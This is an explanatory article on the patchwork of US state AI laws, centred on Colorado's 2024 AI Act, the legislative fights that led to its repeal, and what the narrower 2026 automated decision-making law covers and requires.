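# Colorado's AI Act rewrite and the patchwork of US state AI laws

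## US state AI law and the terms it uses

Most US law specific to artificial intelligence comes from state legislatures. Congress has passed no general AI statute, but states have passed laws on hiring software, chatbots, faked images and the safety of the largest AI models. People in the field often call these laws a patchwork because a company with customers in several states may have different duties in each.

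In May 2024, Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act), which the National Law Review described as the first broad state restrictions on private companies that use AI. Two years later, before the 2024 Act had taken effect, the legislature repealed it and replaced it with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 law), which applies from January 1, 2027.

### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

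Some federal law applies to AI. Older statutes on discrimination, credit and consumer fraud cover a decision whether a person or a program made it. Congress has also passed a few narrow measures, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which targets intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. That act is the only federal entry in the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage*, a list of laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 that affect private AI companies. The other 27 entries come from 14 states.

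Congress does not appear close to passing a general AI statute. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the November elections was a weak measure on AI's electricity costs. After reviewing the year's state legislative sessions, the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) told its clients to plan for 50 different regulatory frameworks.

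States have a general power to legislate for the welfare of their residents without permission from Congress, and they have mostly used it to add AI rules to existing bodies of law. Colorado put its 2024 Act into the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, and the 2026 law takes over the same part of the code. Illinois amended its civil rights law, the Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, and Connecticut amended its Data Privacy Act, effective July 2026. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025), a law firm's tracker, lists the Illinois and Connecticut amendments among new laws.

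The choice of statute affects enforcement. Under a consumer-protection law, the attorney general can usually use existing powers and penalties, while under a civil-rights law, individuals can often file complaints with an agency.

State attorneys general do most of the enforcing. An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer, elected in most states, who can investigate a company, ask a court to stop a practice and seek civil penalties. Their offices have limited staff, so the number of cases they bring depends on their budgets and priorities as well as on the statute.

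### The terms

One example covers most of the vocabulary. Suppose a software company sells a program that scores apartment applicants, and a landlord uses the scores to choose tenants.

The software company is the *developer*, which is whoever builds, sells or substantially modifies an AI or decision system. The landlord is the *deployer*, the business or public body that uses the system on people. Legislatures separate the two because the developer knows what data went into the program, while the deployer knows who was turned away. A bank that builds its own credit model is both.

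The landlord's choice of tenant is a *consequential decision*, meaning a decision about whether someone gets something important, or on what terms, such as a job, a home, a loan, insurance, health care, schooling or public benefits. The term does not cover recommending a film.

Under discrimination law, the landlord could be at fault in two ways. Intentional discrimination means treating people differently because of race, sex, religion or another protected trait, as when the landlord tells the software company to mark down applicants of one religion. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice harms one protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose the program counts every past eviction filing against an applicant, even those a court dismissed, and as a result approves 60 of every 100 white applicants but only 36 of every 100 Black applicants. The landlord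 may then have to show that the practice serves a legitimate need. The US Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer's diploma and test requirements shut out Black workers without any proven link to the job. It accepted such claims in housing in 2015.

The difference between intent and impact matters more for software than for human managers. An intent case needs evidence of someone's purpose, such as an email or an instruction, but a program trained on past records may produce lopsided results without leaving any such evidence. An impact case can start from the outcome figures alone. A state that bans only intentional discrimination by AI therefore leaves many of the most likely problems to other laws.

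*Algorithmic discrimination* is unlawful different treatment, or unlawful unequal impact on a protected group, that results from using an AI system. The rental program's 60-to-36 gap would qualify if the landlord could not justify it. The 2024 Act (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2024) made the phrase a legal term in Colorado, with a definition that covers "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Because the treatment or impact must be unlawful, a gap in outcomes is not enough on its own.

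An *impact assessment* is a written review of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards, made before or during its use. The landlord might have to record what the score is for, what data it draws on and how approval rates differ between groups. Supporters want the review because it makes someone look at the figures before a tenant complains. Opponents object that every covered firm must pay for it, including those whose software does no harm.

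A *cure period* is the time a company gets to fix a violation before the state may sue. Colorado's 2026 bill had a 60-day cure period when it reached the Senate floor in May, according to a summary on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. A cure period protects a firm that made an honest mistake, but it also means that a firm may face no penalty for a first violation if it fixes the problem in time.

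A *private right of action* lets an injured person, not only the state, sue under a law. LexBlog noted that Oregon's 2026 chatbot law includes one, with statutory damages. These are amounts set in the law, so a user doesn't have to prove a financial loss. Businesses tend to fight private rights of action harder than almost any other clause, because thousands of users can sue even if the attorney general does not. The bill that BillTrack50 summarized created no new private right of action, but people in Colorado can still sue under existing discrimination law.

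*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by valid federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would not displace state law unless enacted, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reports that it soon drew harsh criticism from key members of both parties. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws directs federal lawyers to challenge them in court and threatens states' funding, but the laws stay in force until Congress or a court displaces them.

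### Five designs

State AI laws differ most in what triggers a legal duty. Five designs cover most of the laws that matter for private companies, though a single statute often combines two or three.

Colorado's 2024 Act is the standard example of risk-based duties on systems. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one, to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Duties of this kind apply to the system as a whole and begin before anyone has been harmed, which is both their main attraction and the reason businesses find them burdensome. The companies that hold the records can detect a pattern that a rejected tenant would miss after seeing only one refusal.

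Colorado's 2026 law instead attaches notice and appeal rights to individual decisions. It covers *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT), which turns personal data into scores, rankings, predictions or recommendations about a person. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, lists the main rights as notice, correction of wrong data and human review after a bad outcome. These rights cost a company less than a standing risk-management program, but their effect depends heavily on whether the rejected person reads the notice, suspects a mistake and asks for a review.

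Texas bans intentional misuse of AI. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, among other purposes. The original bill was much broader. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* recounts that lawmakers removed many of the duties on private companies and applied them only to public bodies, but kept some transparency rules for private deployers. An honest business can comply with such a ban at little expense, while prosecutors have the harder job of proving intent.

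Other laws require that people be told when they are dealing with AI. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, programs that people talk to for company or emotional support, requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is not human. New York passed a similar law the same year, and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 14 more in the first half of 2026. Most also address self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Legislatures led by each party have passed such laws.

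Finally, some state laws impose safety duties on developers of the largest models, often called frontier models. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires these developers to adopt a safety framework, assess the most serious risks and report critical incidents to the state. These duties concern catastrophes, such as a biological weapons attack or a large-scale hack, and have little to do with decisions such as who gets an apartment. New York has a comparable law, and Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026 that adds yearly audits by outside firms.

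### How many laws there are

Published totals differ widely, mainly because trackers disagree about what counts as an AI law. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation for clients, counts almost anything related to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* includes study committees, budget items for AI education, self-driving cars and facial recognition. The Center on Technology Policy at New York University counts enacted AI laws and keeps laws on data centers separate. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with members from industry and academia, counts only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, gives a figure for bills introduced in 2026.

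| Tracker | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState, all AI-related bills | 1,208 introduced, 144 enacted | no figure |
| Engine, AI-related bills | no figure | more than 1,500 introduced |
| Brennen, enacted AI laws without data centers | 121 by July 1, 159 by year's end | 109 by July 1 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, private-sector bills | 210 introduced, 20 passed or enacted | no figure |

MultiState's other page gives 145 enactments for 2025 instead of 144. MultiState's breakdown explains much of the larger gap, between 144 and 20. Of the 144 laws, 27 imposed no requirements, 22 bound only public bodies, and 67 dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic faked images, video or audio. The remaining 28 imposed specific duties on private developers or deployers, and most of those were narrow rules for one profession or use. Laws like Colorado's are a small part of state AI legislation. In the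 Future of Privacy Forum's chart of 2025 bills by category, 11.7% concerned automated decisions or high-risk AI, and 2.1% were comprehensive AI bills.

Engine found bills in 45 states in 2026, against all 50 in MultiState's 2025 count, but Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years. Many states also let unfinished bills carry over into the next year, so adding the two years together would count some bills twice. Brennen's count of 109 stops at July 1, before California had enacted anything that year, so the full-year total will be higher. California has since passed several laws on chatbots and digital replicas, according to Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, a December release from a technology trade association that wants one national standard.

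By midyear, states had enacted only about 10% fewer AI laws than at the same point in 2025, but those laws came from 29 states instead of 39.

### Colorado's steps, 2024 to 2027

Colorado's two laws are part of a longer run of legislation. CAID, which keeps a tracker of state AI bills, counts more than 108 AI-related bills in Colorado since 2021 and thirteen core AI laws. The dates that matter for the repeal are these:

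- **May 17, 2024:** Governor Jared Polis signs the 2024 Act, as Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records. The start date is February 1, 2026.
- **August 2025:** In a special session held partly to deal with AI, lawmakers postpone the start to June 30, 2026.
- **April 27, 2026:** A federal court order blocks enforcement of the 2024 Act during a legal challenge, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The challenger is xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded.
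- **May 12, 2026:** The legislature passes the 2026 law, by the timeline of Digital Policy Alert.
- **May 14, 2026:** Polis signs it, an event covered in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).
- **January 1, 2027:** The 2026 law begins to apply to decisions made on or after that day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) added a caveat in May, that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the start.

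## Colorado's 2024 AI Act and how it came to be repealed

Most of the arguments that led to the 2024 Act's repeal were about particular clauses, above all the test for which systems the Act covered and the duty it placed on the companies that built or used them.

### Which systems counted as high-risk

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classified an AI system as high-risk if it made a consequential decision about a Colorado resident or was a "substantial factor" in making one. The Act covered decisions in eight areas: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A decision could count if it affected cost or terms, so charging a tenant higher rent might qualify, as well as refusing to rent to them.

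A substantial factor had to assist in making the decision, be capable of altering the outcome and come from an AI system. If a landlord's agent read an applicant's software-generated score alongside references and pay slips, the score would assist the decision and a low one could change it, so the software would be high-risk. The state would not need to show that the score had changed any particular decision. The definition also covered any prediction or recommendation about a person that a company used as "a basis" for deciding, even if it was not the only one. Keeping a human in charge therefore did not exempt a company from the Act.

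The Act's definition of a high-risk system excluded some systems, such as those intended for a narrow procedural task. It also excluded a list of everyday technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and anti-fraud tools without facial recognition, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Since that was already the test for a high-risk system, the list gave companies little extra protection.

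### Reasonable care and the presumption of compliance

The act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Protected traits included race, sex, age, religion, disability, limited proficiency in English, genetic information and reproductive health. Only the developer's duty was limited to risks from the uses it had intended and contracted for.

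"Reasonable care" is an open-ended standard, so the Act gave companies a way to show they had met it. If a company had carried out its specific duties under the Act and followed any rules the attorney general adopted, a court would presume that the company had used reasonable care. The attorney general could rebut the presumption with evidence.

Suppose the landlord reviews the scoring program every year, but the 60-to-36 gap in approvals remains, with no good justification. The presumption would give the landlord an advantage at the start of a case brought by the attorney general, who might overcome it by showing that the reviews were careless or that the landlord saw the gap and did nothing. A rejected tenant who sued under housing law would not face the presumption, because it applied only in the attorney general's cases under the Act.

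### What companies had to do

A developer had to tell each deployer about the system's foreseeable uses, its known harmful uses, the general type of data used to train it and its limitations. It also had to explain how it had tested the system for discrimination and how a person should monitor it. Where feasible, it had to supply whatever the deployer needed for an impact assessment. A bank that built a credit model only for its own use did not have to produce this documentation.

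Developers also had to publish a statement describing the kinds of high-risk systems they offered and how they managed the risk of discrimination. If a developer found through testing that a system in use had caused discrimination, or probably had, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of. A credible report from a deployer started the same 90-day period, so a problem found by one landlord could be reported to the others using the program.

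The deployer's list was longer, and small firms could skip part of it:

| Deployer's duty | Timing | Did it apply to exempt small deployers? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Throughout use | Yes |
| Risk-management program | Throughout use, with regular updates | No |
| Impact assessment | On deployment, yearly, and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available | No |
| Review for actual discrimination | Yearly | No |
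| Public statement on the company's website | Periodic updates | No |
| Notice to the person | Before the decision | Yes |
| Reasons, correction of data and appeal | After an adverse decision | Yes |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Yes |

The risk-management program had to be reasonable given the company's size, the sensitivity of its data, and a recognized framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An impact assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data, results and performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken against that risk. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and a similar assessment done for another law could count. The attorney general could demand these records, but the public could not get them through an open-records request.

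After an adverse decision, the deployer had to tell the affected person the main reasons for it, how much the AI system had contributed, and the type and source of the data the system had used. The person could correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review if technically feasible.

### Exemptions and penalties

The small-deployer exemption was narrow. A company qualified if it had fewer than 50 full-time employees, did not train the system on its own data, used the system as the developer intended and gave consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. A property manager with 20 employees that met these conditions still owed applicants reasonable care, notice and an appeal.

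The definition of algorithmic discrimination contained another exemption, for using a system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". An employer could therefore use software to reach groups it had overlooked without this counting as discrimination under the Act. The definition also excluded a company's tests of its own systems for bias.

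Insurers could comply by following Colorado's separate insurance rules, and banks by meeting equivalent standards from their own regulators. Companies did not have to disclose trade secrets, but a deployer that withheld information had to tell the consumer and explain why.

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so individuals could not sue under it. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice under the state's consumer-protection law. The Act gave no dollar figure, but The Colorado Sun (2025) reported a fine of up to $20,000 per violation. A company had a defense if it found and fixed the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. The state did not have to give a company time to fix a violation before suing.

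### Signed with reservations

The bill passed both chambers in four weeks. It was introduced on April 10, 2024, passed the Senate on May 3 and passed the House on May 8 (FastDemocracy, 2024). The House vote was 41 to 22, with about half a dozen Democrats joining most Republicans against it, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The Senate vote was 28 to 7.

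Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the Senate majority leader, was the main sponsor and drew on a Connecticut bill. Brianna Titone led the effort in the House. The Colorado Sun's report on the signing (2024) quoted Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, who traced the bill's origins to model legislation from a human-resources software company. The company, Workday, welcomed the Act but said it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut and elsewhere, not in Colorado.

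Other companies opposed the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Polis to veto it, arguing that no one had properly studied where existing law fell short. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, objected that the definition of AI could cover all software. It also predicted that people would appeal any decision they disliked, because they could not tell which ones involved discrimination.

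Polis signed the bill anyway, and sent lawmakers a letter explaining his doubts. According to Pluribus News, he called the Act a "complex compliance regime" and asked lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before 2026. The delayed start left time for changes, and Polis had told reporters earlier that month that this made him comfortable with the bill.

Twenty-seven days after the Act was signed, Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would enforce it, and Rodriguez, the senator who had written it, joined Polis in seeking to rework it. In a joint letter of June 13 (State of Colorado, 2024), the three promised to narrow the definition of AI, put more of the burden on developers than on small firms using bought software, and replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. They also wanted the "right of appeal" to mean a complaint to the attorney general. These changes would have removed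 much of what made the Act distinctive.

### The task force and the first rewrite

The legislature had set up the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, whose 26 listed members included lawmakers, academics, business groups, unions and consumer advocates. They met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. The task force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted proposed changes by how close the members were to agreement. The members reported apparent consensus only on "a handful of relatively minor" changes. They thought they could agree on a clearer definition of consequential decisions with more time.

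They were deadlocked on the "substantial factor" test, the duty of care, the small-business exemption, a cure period, trade secrets and the right to appeal. Those issues determined which companies the Act covered and what it could require of them.

Rodriguez introduced a rewrite, Senate Bill 25-318, on April 28, 2025 (Colorado General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections*, 2025). The session had nine days left. The bill would have delayed many of the costliest duties until 2027 and raised the small-business threshold from 50 workers to 100, according to KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025).

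No witness supported SB25-318 at the committee hearing on May 5. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists the technology association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce as opposed, three other industry groups as seeking amendments, and the Colorado AFL-CIO, a labor federation, as neutral. Kjersten Forseth, the federation's lobbyist, said industry had already received 90% of what it wanted. Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association warned that the bill would cover every approved or declined card payment. The bill's exemption for anti-fraud software did not cover consequential decisions, which under the new wording included denial of a good or service.

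Rodriguez then moved to shelve his own bill, and the committee agreed 5–2. Later that day Polis, Weiser and four other Democratic officeholders, including US Senator Michael Bennet, asked lawmakers to delay the Act until January 2027. A last attempt at a delay also failed, which *Colorado's AI Act* (Simon, 2025) attributes to a filibuster by Titone.

### The August 2025 special session

Polis got another chance when federal tax changes caused a shortfall in the state budget. His *Call for the First Extraordinary Session of the Seventy-Fifth General Assembly* (Polis, 2025) added the Act to the agenda, citing the almost $5 million a year that state agencies would need to implement it.

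Titone disputed the figure, telling Denver7 (*Colorado's AI regulations will be under the microscope during special legislative session*, 2025) that nonpartisan staff had found in 2024 that the bill needed no appropriation. The governor's office replied that staff would not normally budget for costs two fiscal years away. It added that the Judicial Department now expected to spend at least $1.4 million, double its earlier estimate.

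Lawmakers introduced four bills to change the Act. The most drastic, from Republican Senator Mark Baisley, would have repealed it outright. A Senate committee rejected that bill 3 to 2 on August 21, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025). Negotiations came to center on Rodriguez's bill, which would have replaced the Act with disclosure duties and a right to correct data, and made developers and deployers share liability.

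As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) would have made the developer and deployer "jointly and severally liable" for any violation of law that resulted from the deployer's use of the system, according to its official summary. Under that rule, an injured person can collect the full award from either company. The rejected tenant would not have to work out whether the software company or the landlord was more at fault. But the software company might have to pay for the landlord's misuse, especially if the landlord had no money.

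By the night of Sunday, August 24, Rodriguez believed he had a deal. He had given up a requirement that companies list the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced an adverse decision. But according to Simon, he had also removed provisions that would have shielded companies from shared liability in some circumstances. The deal had collapsed by Monday morning, and Simon writes that Rodriguez's offer to withdraw the liability amendment came too late.

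Rodriguez blamed the technology industry. In a floor speech quoted in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law* (Wilson, 2025), he said that consumer groups, educators, unions and other businesses had accepted the compromise, but that technology companies would rather go back to the 2024 Act. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said only that the deal "fell short". Simon, who favored the Act, and The Sum & Substance, which described the 2024 rules as widely derided, agree on the importance of shared liability.

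Rodriguez cut his bill down to one change, delaying the Act from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The House briefly preferred October 1, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025), but then accepted June 30. The bill passed the Senate 29 to 3 and the House 48 to 14. Democrats cast all but two of the votes against it, many because they opposed the delay. The governor signed the bill on August 28, according to Plural's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025).

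### The working group and the repeal

In October 2025 Polis chose and convened a group that met in private. Business and technology members often opposed civil-rights and labor members, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). On March 17, 2026, Polis announced that the group had unanimously agreed on a draft.

The draft resolved the liability dispute by dividing responsibility according to each company's share of fault. A developer would not be at fault if a deployer used the system in a way the developer had not intended, marketed or contracted for. Companies would have 90 days to cure a violation, which the enacted law shortened to 60. They would also have to offer human review when "commercially reasonable". The draft replaced the Act's audit requirements with notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado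 AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026).

The vote was unanimous, but Titone told KUNC (2026) that the yes votes came with "many caveats". Rodriguez said his priorities were letting people find out about a decision and correct mistakes.

Rodriguez introduced the replacement on May 1 with Senate President James Coleman. Positions at the hearing four days later differed sharply from those in 2025. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the technology association and the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado in support. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports, the research institute Data & Society, and a communications workers' union wanted changes. No listed witness opposed the bill outright.

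According to the official history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate passed the bill on May 7 by 34 to 1, and the House passed it on May 9 by 57 to 6. The House also voted 50 to 13 that day on a question other than passage. Because the House had amended the bill, the Senate voted again on May 12, and Polis signed it on May 14. Both chambers repealed the Act by larger margins than when they passed it.

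Polis did not get everything he had asked for in June 2024. The 2026 law still requires advance notice, and a person can still ask the deployer for human review without going through the attorney general. The law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the mandatory impact assessments.

### Why the legislature repealed the Act

Compliance cost was the most common objection, but nobody could measure it because the Act never took effect. The best figures are the state's own estimates, which ranged from $2.5 million to $5 million for its agencies and don't cover private firms. Some critics also blamed the Act for a decision by Palantir, a large data-analysis company, to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026. The Sum & Substance reports the accusation but offers no evidence that the Act caused the move.

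Cost helps explain why Polis kept reopening the law, but it is a weaker explanation for why the 2025 attempts failed. Senate Bill 25-318 would have exempted more firms and postponed the costliest duties, yet the technology association opposed it, partly because companies had only a week to read the bill. In August the industry turned down a simpler disclosure law when it came with shared liability, so by then many companies were evidently more worried about being sued than about paperwork.

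The complaint about unclear definitions has better support in the act's text. "Capable of altering the outcome" could describe almost any score that a person looks at, and the list of excluded technologies was circular. Rules from the attorney general might have settled some of this, but in May 2025 the attorney general had not yet issued them. Still, unclear wording is normally a reason to amend a law rather than repeal it. The harder disagreement was over whether companies should owe a duty of care at all, which better definitions could not have settled.

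Lobbying mattered most in August 2025. Simon cites an Axios Denver count of roughly 150 lobbyists, hired by more than 100 companies and organizations to work on Rodriguez's bill. The deal failed overnight after technology companies objected. Still, the lobbying did not get the Act repealed that month, and the legislature only postponed its effective date. Groups that had wanted a strong law also supported the 2026 bill. They may have judged it the best bill they could get, but their support makes it hard to call the result a victory for lobbyists alone.

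The lawsuit by xAI came too late to have shaped the bill's main terms. The working group published its draft on March 17, and the order halting enforcement came on April 27. The bill followed four days after the order. The suit may have made lawmakers more willing to compromise, but their deadlines are enough to explain the hurry. The legislature's 120-day session, which began on January 14, had to end by May 13, and the Act was due to take effect on June 30. Rodriguez had also introduced his 2025 rewrite in the last days of a session.

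Federal pressure also came too late to explain Polis's objections to the Act, though it gave him another argument for them. Titone argued in 2025 that the federal government's new hostility to AI regulation was behind the push for delay, and President Trump's order threatening states' funding came that December. But Polis had objected to the Act in May 2024, when Trump was out of office, and he convened the working group two months before the order. His office told the Reason Foundation that he had always preferred a strong national policy that overrode state law.

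Colorado's isolation probably made that position more persuasive. The June 2024 letter had promised to keep the state's rules consistent with those elsewhere. A year later, Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill and Connecticut's had stalled. Brittany Morris Saunders, the technology association's president, told senators that Colorado was still alone.

The early promise to rewrite the Act explains more of the repeal than any of these later pressures. Once the governor, the attorney general and the main sponsor had signed the June letter, companies had good reason to expect changes and little incentive to accept the law as written. The question of who would pay when a system discriminated delayed a settlement for almost two years. Agreement came when the working group replaced shared liability with liability based on fault.

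### What the Act's defenders said was lost

Defenders of the Act argued for it mostly before the repeal, while resisting delays and weaker versions. Rodriguez asked the Senate in August 2025 whether companies whose systems decide who gets hired or what tenants pay should "ever be held to account". Titone said large technology companies did not want to be responsible for their products. Forseth was concerned that employers were already using AI on workers, who could not find out when or how.

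The 2026 law partly meets Forseth's objection because it requires notice, but it does less to meet Titone's. Under the 2024 Act, the landlord would have had to check the scoring program for discrimination every year, even if no tenant complained, and report any discrimination found to the attorney general. Discrimination law still applies to a 60-to-36 gap, but the 2026 law does not require the landlord to look for one.

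Some of the Act's supporters had never thought it strong. In 2024 Scherer criticized its weak enforcement, its overly broad exemption for small businesses and a trade-secret clause that companies could abuse, but he still considered it as good a bill as he could hope for. After the special session, Simon wrote that the Act had proved "remarkably difficult to undo" and expected it to survive. Eight months later even Titone voted for the replacement, and FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists her as a cosponsor.

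## What Colorado's 2026 law covers and requires

The 2026 law regulates software according to how a company uses it. For a use to be covered, the software must be automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and its output must "materially influence" a consequential decision in one of seven fields. A use that meets these tests may still be excluded.

These definitions are in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, as enacted. They leave some questions to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by January 1, 2027. The attorney general heads the Colorado Department of Law, which published a first draft of the rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in August and a revised draft in October. The drafts aren't binding, but they suggest how the state's lawyers read the vaguer clauses.

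### Which software counts

Software that processes personal data is ADMT if someone uses its output "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, so a formula that a person wrote to add points for a tenant's income and deduct them for late payments could qualify.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked for a narrower reading of the law. Its letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), urged the attorney general to confirm that the law does not cover tools that apply fixed "if-then" rules, because people have set the criteria and the tools exercise no discretion. The statute contains no general exclusion for such tools. The closest provision exempts spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning or large language models.

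The statute also lists technologies that do not count as ADMT, including antivirus software, calculators, databases, spell-checkers and web hosting. This list protects companies, unlike the one in the 2024 Act, which was circular. The law probably does not cover a landlord who looks up an applicant's name in a database of court records, but it may cover one who buys a score computed from those records.

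### Which decisions count

The seven fields, which the statute calls "covered domains", are education, employment, the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. The list no longer includes legal services, which the 2024 Act covered. Employment means work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so software that chooses among freelance contractors appears to fall outside the law.

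A decision in one of these fields is consequential if it relates to a person's access, eligibility, selection or compensation. Prices and other terms count only if they are reasonably likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny the person's access, or otherwise fundamentally alter it. An extra $10 a month in rent probably would not qualify, but a much larger deposit might. In one example from the August draft, a landlord relies solely on software to set a $2,500 deposit for a three-bedroom apartment, when other tenants have paid between $1,500 and $2,500 for units of the same size. The Colorado Department of Law treats the higher deposit as an adverse outcome that the landlord has to explain.

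The law protects employees, job applicants who live in Colorado, and anyone whose access to an opportunity in Colorado depends on a consequential decision by a company doing business there. Someone in Texas who applies for an apartment in Denver therefore has the same rights as a Denver resident.

The 2026 law covers deployers of any size, including nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, a column published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The 2024 Act exempted small firms from some duties, but the 2026 law drops all of those duties, so losing the exemption affects small firms less than it may seem.

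### When software materially influences a decision

To "materially influence" a decision, a software output must meet two requirements. It must be a "non-de minimis" (more than minimal) factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

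The 2024 Act covered outputs that could have changed the result. The 2026 law requires an actual effect, which should exclude a score that a manager glanced at and ignored. The wording is less clear when software changes how someone makes a decision without changing the result. For example, a leasing agent might see a low score, call two former landlords because of it, and reject the applicant after both complain about damage. The score affected how the agent decided, but the agent could truthfully give the references as the reason.

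Reliance is also hard to prove, because the landlord holds most of the evidence of how much the agent relied on the score. To address this, the October draft would, according to Crenshaw, presume that an output was a material influence if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the result. The company could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information.

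Crenshaw objects that this treats agreement as causation. A trained reviewer who reached the software's conclusion for separate reasons would fall under the presumption, and companies might see less point in having people check the output. He is right that agreement alone proves little. But if the state had to prove reliance in every case, a company could avoid the law by telling its staff to write down some other reason. Letting companies rebut the presumption partly answers his objection, provided they can do so with the records they would normally keep.

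California sets a higher threshold, since its rules apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making.

### The main exclusions

The definition of ADMT excludes a general-purpose chatbot if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision, and if it is subject to an acceptable use policy that forbids such use. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objected that a chatbot loses the exclusion if it fails any one element. It was particularly concerned about the words "configured" and "intended", because a customer may independently decide to use a general chatbot for such decisions. It asked for a rule that a general prohibition in the terms of service is enough.

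A landlord who pastes ten rental applications into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them would probably be a deployer, even if the terms of service prohibit that use, because the landlord evidently intends to use the chatbot in a consequential decision. The chatbot company would have disclosure duties only if someone had marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the product for that kind of use. A separate Colorado law, House Bill 26-1263, regulates chatbots' conversations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), that law includes rules on estimating users' ages, protecting minors and disclosing that the service is AI.

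The law also excludes tools used solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft or route information for human review. A program that condenses a rental application to one page would normally fall outside the law, but it could be covered if it added a score or a recommendation to decline. The distinction is easy to apply but does not always match the risk. A summary that leaves out an applicant's explanation of an old debt could do as much harm as a low score, and the applicant might never learn that the landlord had used software.

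The law does not treat advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search or content moderation as consequential decisions. A listings site can therefore use software to choose who sees an apartment without having to notify the people who aren't shown it, although existing discrimination law still applies. The law also exempts low-stakes processes such as routine scheduling and customer-service triage, as long as they do not materially influence someone's access to a covered opportunity.

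The exclusion for fraud prevention largely addresses the complaint Colorado's bankers made in 2025 about declined card payments. It covers "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", including identity verification, and similar provisions cover cybersecurity, money laundering and economic sanctions. However, a customer whose account a bank wrongly freezes on suspicion of fraud may have no right to an explanation under this law.

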